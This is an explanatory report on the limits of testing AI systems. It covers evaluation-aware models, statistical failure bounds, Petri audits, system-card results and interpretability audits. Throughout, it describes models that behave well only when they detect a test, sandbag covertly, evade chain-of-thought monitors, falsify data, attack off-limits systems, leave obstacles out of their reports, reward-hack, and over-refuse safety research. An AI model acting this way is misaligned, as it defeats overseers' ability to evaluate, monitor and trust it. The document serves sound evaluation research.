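An evaluation regime E is a testing procedure that can produce only a finite set of conversations. A hypothesis θ specifies how the system would behave in every possible conversation by giving the probability π_θ(a | h, z) of each reply a, where h is the conversation so far and z is any cue the system can observe that correlates with being tested, such as the formatting of the prompt. A system is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on z, whether or not it has any concept of a test. A hypothesis is verifiable under E if no other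 hypothesis would produce the same test data with the same probabilities.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees only a finite set of conversations.
2. The system's behaviour can depend on the cue z.
3. Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, give the same behaviour throughout the tests and different behaviour somewhere outside them.

It follows that no test under E can tell θ from θ′. The proof writes the probability of a transcript as a product, averaged over the possible cues:

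> P_θ(transcript) = average over z of ∏ P(questionᵢ | conversation so far) × π_θ(replyᵢ | conversation so far, z)

The evaluator chooses questions in the same way under both hypotheses, and by assumption the replies have the same probabilities. Each transcript therefore has the same probability under θ as under θ′, and so does any score computed from the transcripts.

This conclusion follows mostly from the third assumption, and it would hold even for a system that ignored every cue. The cue adds a reason why behaviour might differ systematically between tests and use, and why more questions of the same kind wouldn't help.

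Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that cross a 10-by-10 grid containing lava. In tests, guardrails always marked the bridge, but in use they appeared only half the time. One agent avoided the lava everywhere. The other took the safe path when it detected many guardrails and a risky shortcut when it didn't. Over 100,000 runs, each failed just under 1 in 10,000 tests, which would have met the city's limit. In use, the first agent failed in 0.024 per cent of runs and the second in 48 per cent.

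Santos-Grueiro also built such a switch into Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. He trained it on about 1,500 examples to output the label "refuse" when its instructions indicated an evaluation and "comply" when they indicated deployment. On new prompts it gave the intended label every time. In 2,880 cases with reworded instructions, it gave the intended label only 15.9 per cent of the time. It gave no valid label in two-thirds of those cases, and it output "comply" in only one of the 1,440 cases with reworded deployment instructions.

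The experiment shows that anyone can cheaply train a small model to behave one way in tests and another way in use. It gives little evidence about whether ordinary training has this effect, because its training rewarded the switch directly and the switch depended heavily on the exact wording. Finding out how often commercial models recognise tests requires measurement rather than proof.

A formula in the same paper limits how much the system's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. Let I be the information, in nats, that the system's observations carry about whether it is in a test, if tests and real use are equally likely. The probability of any given kind of reply can then differ between the two by at most √(2I). If test conversations look exactly like real ones, I is zero and behaviour cannot differ. But to guarantee a difference of at most 1 in 10,000, the city would have to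 keep I below five billionths of a nat, while a cue that completely reveals the test carries 0.69 nats.

Testing is still useful, as Santos-Grueiro stresses. Tests find failures and measure behaviour within the range they cover. He suggests that evidence from inside a model might separate hypotheses that no test can. The city's claim is more modest than the one the theorem rules out, because it concerns the failure rate among a defined set of conversations, not a disposition that holds in every possible one. If the city samples at random from real conversations after they have ended, the assistant has no special cue to react to, and the sample comes from the population that the claim is about. The remaining problem is estimating the failure rate from a sample, which statisticians know how to do.

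### How many clean conversations a claim needs

Suppose the city checks n conversations, drawn independently from real use, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, since at any higher rate a clean result would have been even less likely:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
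>
> n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
>
> p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. Statisticians call the resulting bound the rule of three.

If a review of 100,000 conversations finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000, so a month of one million conversations could still contain about 30 failures. The table applies the rule to other limits. It assumes that a caseworker takes five minutes to read a conversation and recognises every failure, although any caseworker would miss some.

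| Limit on the failure rate | Failures allowed per month | Clean conversations needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 3 million | 250,000 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 30 million | 2.5 million hours |

Testing the assistant against the city's limit of 1 in 10,000 would take more than a year of one caseworker's time, which is reasonable for a system this large. A limit of 1 in 10 million would require 30 million clean conversations, or two and a half years of the assistant's entire traffic. The claim is valid for only three months, so it would expire long before the city had gathered the evidence.

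Requiring a sample with no failures can also often reject good assistants. An assistant that fails in 1 in 20,000 conversations fails half as often as the city allows, but it would get through 30,000 conversations without a failure only about 22 per cent of the time. The city can allow one failure if it reads about 47,000 conversations, or two if it reads about 63,000. The number of tests needed once failures occur isn't "astronomical" for a limit like the city's, although Bloomfield and Rushby describe it that way. The city must choose the sample size and the number of failures allowed before it starts reading. If it could keep reading until the results looked good, it would approve bad assistants more often than one time in twenty.

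Small groups need their own samples. In a random sample of 30,000 conversations, about 600 would be in a language that accounts for 2 per cent of use. If all 600 were clean, the bound for speakers of that language would be 3/600, or 1 in 200, which is no better than the worst case the overall limit already permits. To show that the limit of 1 in 10,000 holds for these speakers, the city would need 30,000 clean conversations in their language.

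### Correlated failures and changing use

The rule of three assumes that test conversations are independent. Suppose that, to save money, the city writes 500 questions and has a program reword each one 200 times. This produces 100,000 test conversations, but if the assistant misunderstands the rule behind a question, it will probably fail on many of the rewordings. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With m = 200 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 100,000 conversations are equivalent to about 4,800 independent ones, and the bound rises from 30 failures a month to about 630. If all the rewordings of a question succeed or fail together, the conversations count as only 500, and the bound is 6,000 failures a month.

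Correlation can also cause failures to cluster in time. If an update breaks the search tool that looks up benefit rules, the assistant may give thousands of people the wrong income limit in one afternoon, after months without an error. A sample from those months would not have included any of these failures.

Changes in use can make the calculation wrong even if the assistant stays the same. Suppose it fails in 1 in 200 conversations about irregular income and never fails elsewhere. If such conversations make up 1 per cent of use, the overall rate is 1 in 20,000 and the city's claim is true. If claims companies' agents then raise their share to 10 per cent, the rate becomes 1 in 2,000, five times the limit. Fraudsters are a bigger problem because they don't choose their questions at random. Once a fraudster finds a phrasing that gets past the assistant's rules, he can use it every time.

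Bloomfield and Rushby say that even for a modest limit such as 1 in 1,000, a statistical test is valid only if testers reproduce the real environment, sample accurately from real use, and judge each result correctly. They also warn about effects that build up over time, such as those of stored data, which for the assistant would include its memory of earlier conversations.

### Failures too rare to observe

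The aviation industry faced this problem decades before AI developers did. A failure that brings down an airliner must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the lifetime of all aircraft of a given type, or about one in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued more generally, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, that testing before use cannot establish reliability at this level.

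Even a long run of trials without a failure gives little assurance that later trials will also be clean. Suppose that before testing, every failure rate from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m will also be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). If m equals n, this is about one half, so after 100,000 clean conversations, the chance that the next 100,000 will be clean is only about 50%. The chance that the next month will be clean, if it has a million conversations, is about 1 in 11.

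Airliners are nevertheless very safe, because engineers also examine how the software was designed and built. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if this examination makes them 95 per cent confident that a system has no faults, they can expect roughly 10n more hours without failure after the first n. A manufacturer can start with a few aircraft and enough evidence to support their first year of flight, then use that year's experience to support the next. The staged release of an AI system is similar, but the method depends on the initial confidence that comes from understanding the design. Bloomfield and Rushby think such understanding is currently infeasible for AI. Without it, the only evidence supporting each stage of a release is that the system has not failed so far, and the earliest users bear more of the risk.

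Researchers have also tried to predict rare failures from near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates, for each test question, the probability that a model will respond with a given bad behaviour. A question with a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing misbehaviour will usually get a clean answer, but its estimated probability is still useful for forecasting. As the number of questions grows, the highest of these probabilities tends to rise in a regular way, so one can fit a line to the highest values and extend it to a much larger number of questions. Hydrologists use a similar method to estimate a thousand-year flood from a century of river levels. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts could predict misbehaviour across up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested.

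If the method worked as well for the benefits assistant, the city could use 30,000 test questions to forecast behaviour over 30 million. But the forecast would not be an upper bound, and it would assume that later questions came from the same mixture as the test questions. Near misses also don't help predict a failure that gives no warning. In the lava simulation, the second agent kept to the safe path whenever there were enough guardrails, so a forecast from those tests would have missed a failure rate of 48 per cent.

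## Tests built by researchers, and evidence from inside the model

Some failures are too rare to appear in any sample of ordinary conversations small enough for the city to read. Researchers therefore build situations in which a failure would be likely, and watch what the model does. They might give an agent access to a password it has no permission to use, or a task it cannot complete honestly. These tests have uncovered a lot of misbehaviour, but when a test finds none, the result is hard to interpret because recent models often detect that they are being tested. Researchers have responded by examining the model's internal workings and reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. Both help, although the written reasoning is becoming less informative.

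### How a constructed test works

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool, also called Petri, that automates most of the work of testing a model. Suppose the city worries that its benefits assistant will tell a landlord whether a tenant's housing benefit has come through. A tester begins by describing the scenario in plain English in a "seed instruction", which might read: "Play a landlord who claims to be helping his tenant. Give the assistant a tool for looking up payments. Be friendly, and don't mention the payment until your fifth message."

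A language model called the auditor then runs the test on the target model. According to Anthropic, the auditor can write the target's instructions, invent tools for it, send it messages and make up the tools' results. No payment database exists, so when the target looks up the tenant, the auditor writes a plausible record. The auditor can also write the opening words of the target's reply, or roll the conversation back and try a different approach.

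Another model, the judge, reads the transcript, quotes the relevant passages, and then scores the conversation from 0 to 1 on each of 36 default dimensions, such as deceiving the user. Anthropic found that the judge invented fewer details when it had to quote first. Researchers read the most interesting transcripts, revise the seed instruction and run the test again.

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models each served as auditor, which gave 555 transcripts per target, and the same five judged every transcript. Anthropic saw slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own developer. Averaging over several judges reduces any such bias but doesn't remove it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results.

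Petri is good at finding odd behaviour nobody had thought to look for. In one set of tests, the models worked as agents inside fictional companies whose files contained evidence of wrongdoing. Some tried to report the company to outsiders even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. They seemed to react partly because the situation resembled a whistleblowing story. A benefits assistant with an email tool and the same habit might report a resident because her file resembles a fraud case.

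But Petri can't measure the failure rate in the city's claim. Its scores depend on which scenarios were written, so Anthropic warns that they are rarely useful in absolute terms and mainly serve to compare models. The 555 transcripts also came from only 111 scenarios. Even if none of the scenarios produced a failure and they were a random sample of real use, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 37.

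Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs develops the current version, *Inspect Petri*, with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The tool therefore no longer belongs only to a company whose models it tests.

### Companies testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal alignment tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but gave more wrong answers.

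A developer can't tune its model to a rival's unpublished tests, so the results are harder to dismiss as self-grading. They also show why a single safety score is unhelpful. A benefits assistant that refuses too often leaves residents without advice, and one that guesses gives them bad advice. The council has to decide which failure is worse before it can say which model did better. The exchange relied on artificial scenarios, and each company chose what to test. Anthropic says Petri's original 111 seed instructions approximately reproduce its half of the exchange, so outsiders can repeat that part on newer models.

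### Results for GPT-6 Astra and its successors

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), compares the model with an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol. One test checks whether the agent accepts a second model's decision to block a command as unsafe. In another, the agent works on an extremely hard hacking exercise and can cheat by breaking into a nearby off-limits server. In a test of how agents influence each other, the agent finds a message board where other agents have apparently left instructions to do improper things, such as disclose private information.

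Two outside organisations also tested Astra before its release. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage, gave it a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. AISI set it difficult security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, so the agent could attack unrelated software projects. AISI used a version of Petri in which language models simulated every tool, so no real project was at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results.

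| Unwanted behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round a blocked command | 5% | 0% | OpenAI |
| Works around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% | OpenAI |
| Attacks the off-limits server | 55.4% | 0% | OpenAI |
| Follows improper instructions on the message board | 52% | 0% | OpenAI |
| Causes an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in office tasks | 8.0% | 3.0% | OpenAI |
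| Falsifies data | 36% (36 of 100 runs) | 0.17% (17 of 10,000) | Apollo Research |
| Completes an attack on an outside software project | 6.3% | 29.2% | AISI |

OpenAI wrote most of these tests to provoke failures, so the percentages don't estimate how often either model misbehaves in ordinary use. In the office tasks, the agents had instructions about when to ask the user for approval. Without those instructions, Sol's rate was 18.8 per cent and Astra's was 3.4 per cent.

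Astra did better than Sol on every test except AISI's, where it did much worse. This is surprising because AISI's test resembles the one with the off-limits server. In both, the agent faces a hard security task and can attack something outside that task. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on such planted targets, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Training to the test therefore probably doesn't explain Astra's rate of zero on the two planted servers, but that result didn't predict what Astra would do in AISI's similar test. OpenAI warns that the result is limited evidence about other tasks.

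The wording of the instructions made a large difference. According to the system card, Astra took such out-of-scope actions in 60 of 499 runs when AISI's instructions left open whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. These counts don't match the 29.2 per cent that AISI published later in September, and the two shouldn't be combined. Astra also often asked for permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Agents that deal with a benefits office would receive automated replies all the time.

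AISI also tests whether models sabotage AI safety research when they work as coding assistants. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed sabotage by four earlier models, although two Claude models frequently refused to help with safety research. AISI found no sabotage by Astra either, and very few refusals.

OpenAI's internal tests contributed to its decision not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says in Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users accurately what it had done. Her statement doesn't include the failure rates or the threshold the model had to meet.

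OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the system card for the new model and its sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This is similar to one of the two faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. The new fault may be milder, but outsiders would need figures for GPT-6.1 and the new models to know.

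### How often models recognise tests

The identifiability theorem in the previous section implies that more tests of the same kind won't expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, so it matters how often models recognise tests.

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by having another model read the target's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, and flag passages stating that it is being tested. Apollo found such passages in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At Astra's maximum effort, the share was 50.6 per cent. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. This applies to Apollo's own figure of 17 falsifications in 10,000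 runs. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

In March 2026 OpenAI published a study of a wider habit it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. In one example, a model had instructions not to use code for its calculations. It considered using code anyway, but complied because it reasoned that a monitor would see this. That reason would no longer apply if the model thought nobody was watching.

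OpenAI tracked the habit during a stage of o3's training that came before any safety training and rewarded the model for solving problems. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although none of the training tasks were alignment tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise in metagaming, because metagaming also rose where reasoning stayed about the same length.

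In one test, the incentives also affected how o3's reasoning about being evaluated changed over training. This reasoning increased in the version where o3 learned that a score above a threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform, but not in the version where a score below the threshold would block deployment.

Alignment training doesn't reliably remove metagaming. In a test that tempts a model to falsify a log, the share of samples with metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent between the end of that stage and o3's release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI doesn't know whether o3's motives had improved or it had only stopped writing about its graders. In the test that rewards underperformance, both rates rose, with misbehaviour going from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

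*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. The researchers first trained o3 to reason about rules against covert actions, such as lying to users or secretly underperforming. Across 26 tests, its rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. They then experimented with the model's reasoning and found that this awareness made covert actions less frequent and its absence made them more frequent. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests.

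### Making tests more realistic

Testers can also try to make their scenarios more convincing. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. Anthropic also rewrote the seed instructions with more specific names, places and background. Together, the two changes reduced the Claude models' expressed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3 per cent. This figure excludes any awareness the models did not express.

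Most of the models misbehaved about as often as before. The models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but Anthropic suspects this was because the temptations were now less obvious and some models missed them. In a later project, researchers in Anthropic's Fellows Program gave the auditor instructions, tools and code from real deployments. The audits' average win rate on realism rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, but the rate of cheating on tasks, the misbehaviour they were studying, again didn't change significantly.

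These results are more reassuring than the experiment with o3, but the two may be compatible. Petri's changes removed only about half of the awareness that models expressed, and nobody knows how much unexpressed awareness remained. Some clues are also impossible to remove. Souly and colleagues distinguish clues in the environment, such as a tool that returns inconsistent results, from clues in the task itself. A tester can repair the tool, but a test of whether an assistant will switch off its own monitoring has to give it a chance to do so, and that alone may look suspicious.

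Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had worked out that nobody could be hurt, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But models from other developers have wrongly described real systems as simulated before taking actions they weren't allowed to take, so a model that is careful only when it thinks its environment is real could still do damage.

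### Probes, features and steering

Internal evidence could help because a model may represent that it is probably being tested even when its replies don't reveal this. At each layer, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Anyone with access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can record the activations and compare them across situations.

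A probe is a simple classifier that reads activations. Researchers collect examples with known labels, such as honest and deceptive replies, and fit a formula that separates them:

> score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the researchers fit to the examples, and b is a constant. The probe flags the reply if the score is above a chosen threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained such a probe on a Llama model. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive replies in their tests. They still considered this insufficient as a robust defence. A 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million conversations, which some systems could handle in a month.

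A probe can find only what someone already has examples of. Feature analysis is more exploratory. A common method trains a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of patterns from a very large dictionary:

> x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training keeps nearly all the f's at zero for any given text, so a few features account for most of what the model is representing. To find out what a feature means, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly. If one responds to stories about exams, inspections and hidden cameras, they might label it "being tested", though this is their interpretation and could be wrong.

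Steering checks such an interpretation by changing the model. Researchers add a multiple of a feature to the activations while the model is running, or subtract it:

> x′ = x + αd

In 2024 Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a Claude model, and the bridge then came up in the model's replies to almost anything. This was much better evidence that the feature represented the bridge than a list of texts that activated it would have been, because changing the feature changed the model's behaviour.

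Anthropic applied the same idea to evaluation awareness in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When it suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a scenario as fake, misbehaviour increased in some tests. This kind of experiment estimates what the model would do if it didn't suspect a test. But suppressing a pattern can impair the model in other ways, so some of the extra misbehaviour might just be confusion. If the behaviour doesn't change, the researchers may have suppressed the wrong pattern or only part of the right one.

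### Auditing games

An internal examination that finds nothing is informative only if the same methods find problems known to exist. In an auditing game, one group of researchers gives a model a hidden flaw and another tries to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. One of the supposed biases was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the biases, and it also exploited others that appeared only in the documents. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward models, even when that was worse for users.

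Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it. A city that buys access to a commercial model usually has the same limited access as the fourth team.

The successful teams could look inside the model, but they also had the training data, which contained the invented documents. The game therefore shows that more access helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the model's internals. All four teams also knew that there was something to find, whereas a team that finds nothing in a real audit has to decide whether to keep looking.

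*AuditBench* (2026), a successor by some of the same researchers and others, reports weaker results for internal methods. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly opposing AI regulation. Asking a model directly doesn't reveal its behaviour. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, so researchers can compare how much each tool helps. Internal tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that generated varied prompts and analysed the replies. Some tools that worked well by themselves didn't help the agent.

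The two results don't necessarily conflict. Human experts played the first game, while an AI agent played the second and may have lacked the skill to use the internal tools. For now, a developer that reports an internal examination should also report how often the same people, using the same tools, found flaws that someone else had planted. Even a high success rate would leave some doubt, because a flaw that arises in ordinary training may be less distinct than a planted one.

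### Reading the model's reasoning

The chain of thought is the easiest internal evidence to examine, because the model writes it in ordinary language. It can also settle questions that the model's actions leave open. For example, if a model does badly on a test of dangerous skills, its answers alone won't show whether it lacks the skills or is deliberately underperforming (known as sandbagging), but its reasoning might. However, a model doesn't have to write down everything that influences its answer, and it may be able to choose what to write.

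OpenAI measures how informative a model's chain of thought is by having a second language model, the monitor, use it to judge what the first model did. The score is the share of problem cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that flagged everything would score zero. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol across most lengths of reasoning. Most of the decline occurred because Astra writes less and often leaves out evidence the monitor needs. The gap narrows when Astra's reasoning is longer, but in a couple of tests it didn't close. In one of them, something in a health question influenced Astra's answer, but its reasoning gave a different justification that sounded independent.

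Astra is also far better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow rules as they reasoned, such as alternating capital and lower-case letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (short pieces of text), Astra followed the rules 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. When asked a trivia question and told to think about anything else, Astra described a sunlit desk with a ceramic mug in its chain of thought and then gave the correct answer. A monitor reading that chain of thought would learn nothing about how Astra reached the answer.

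OpenAI tested whether a model could use this ability to hide misbehaviour by telling Astra to carry out secret sabotage during real coding tasks. Astra was much better than Sol at getting past monitors that saw only its reasoning. It almost never got past a specialised monitor that also saw its actions, although it sometimes kept OpenAI's regular monitoring system from raising the most urgent kind of alarm. Sandbagging is harder to catch because it may involve no incriminating action. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already covertly sandbagging on safety tasks it disliked.

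OpenAI replies that Astra mostly evaded monitors when told to, and that it found no sign of Astra hiding complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. If a task is hard enough to require written reasoning, the reasoning should still be visible, but Astra can do many more tasks without writing anything than earlier models could. OpenAI doesn't know why control over the chain of thought increased so much, though it is fairly confident that it didn't directly grade the chain of thought in training. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

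OpenAI justifies releasing Astra, which is harder to monitor, by pointing to its better results on alignment tests. This argument is weaker than it looks, because researchers rely on the chain of thought to find out whether a model behaved well only because it recognised the test. If Astra writes down less of its thinking, Apollo's figure of 50.6 per cent may understate how often the model recognised a test.

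### What a clean result supports

Suppose the developer of the city's model ran a set of Petri scenarios about residents' private records, then suppressed the model's recognition of tests, and also had auditors examine its features and its reasoning. If none of this turned up a problem, the developer could reasonably make a statement like this:

This version of the model did not give out another person's records in any of 181 scenarios designed to make it do so. It behaved the same way when we suppressed the internal patterns we associate with recognising a test. Auditors who had found three out of four planted flaws in similar models found no sign that it would behave differently in use.

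This is evidence against a particular kind of bad disposition, and we can roughly estimate how strong it is. Suppose the city initially sees a 10 per cent chance that the model would leak records in use while behaving well in tests it recognised. Suppose also that the scenarios would expose such a model half the time, and that a sound model always passes. A clean result then lowers the probability to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.9), or about 5 per cent. If the auditors would expose three quarters of the bad models that passed the scenarios, a clean audit lowers it further, to about 1.4 per cent.

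The second step assumes that the two checks fail independently. A model could pass both for the same reason if it recognises tests without writing this down and the auditors can't find that recognition among its features. In the worst case, the audit adds no evidence and the probability stays at 5 per cent. The developer can make independence more plausible by giving the audit to people who didn't write the scenarios, and by testing these auditors on planted flaws that the scenarios missed.

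The city can't get a failure rate from this evidence, because the 1.4 per cent is the chance that the model has a hidden flaw, not the share of conversations in which it fails. A model without such a flaw can still make ordinary mistakes. The developer also tested only the model, so the city should run the scenarios again on the complete assistant, with several wordings of its instructions.

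## Replaying real conversations with a model before its release

A random sample of real conversations would give the city the failure rate that constructed tests can't, but only after residents have started using the new model. A developer can estimate this rate before release by replaying conversations that people had with the current model. The developer cuts each conversation off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply.

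OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) studies this method, which it calls deployment simulation. The forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, but one was too low by a factor of 21, so for now the method is better at spotting large changes between models than at showing that a model stays within a limit like the city's 1 in 10,000.

### How a replay works

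Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, divide the method into five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to real use.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
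4. The researchers add any important finds to their list and fix the instructions for a grader, a language model that labels each reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a resident asked the benefits assistant last month whether her son's apprentice wage counts as household income. The developer takes the conversation up to her question and has the new model answer it. She never sees the new answer, so it harms nobody if it is wrong.

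Most safety tests lack the fifth step. A score on a constructed test is not a prediction about ordinary use, so nobody can later show it was wrong.

### How well the forecasts did

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user to depend emotionally on the model. Most of the other nine involved deception, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

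They compared replay with two simpler methods. One assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. The other uses OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave and cover nine of the content categories. To turn a test score into a forecast, the researchers fitted a line for each category:

> log(rate in real use) = α × log(failure rate on difficult prompts) + β

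They had only three earlier models to fit each line to, so this was not a very strong competitor.

Replay predicted the direction of large changes well. In 13 cases across the three model updates, the real rate in one of those nine categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay got the direction right in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, because neither model had produced any extremist content on them. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times. A developer doesn't know before release which changes will be large, so it can't rely on replay being right 12 times out of 13. Nine of the 13 cases also came from earlier releases that the researchers analysed afterwards.

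Forecasting the actual rates was harder. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
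| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

To score a forecast p against K flagged replies out of N, Williams and colleagues used a standard measure of how surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were right:

> loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Replay had a lower, and so better, loss than a forecast that reused the previous model's rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. Its biggest success, on lying about tools, almost exactly offset its biggest failure, on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference. The study therefore doesn't support the hypothesis that replay forecasts better than assuming no change. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which made that assumption hard to beat. Among the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay's forecast was closer in 8.

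Replay had a lower loss than the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories and a lower average loss. To test whether this could be due to chance, the researchers calculated the average difference in loss for all 512 combinations of signs on the nine differences. Only 24 gave an average at least as favourable to replay, so p = 24/512, or 0.047.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. These were the only forecasts it made entirely before the release, and they did not clearly beat either simpler method (p = 0.13). After the release, the team improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. This lowered p to 0.006. The team then found two mistakes in its comparison figures, both of which had favoured replay, and correcting them raised p to 0.047. Although the team made the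 new forecasts without seeing the outcomes, it used software updated after the release, and it does not count the final figure as confirmatory. It published all three results.

### Calculator hacking

The study's best success and its worst failure both involve calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 repeatedly used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The researchers class this as reward hacking, or earning reward in training without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. The benefits assistant would do something similar if it told a resident that it had looked up the current rules when it had only added up her income.

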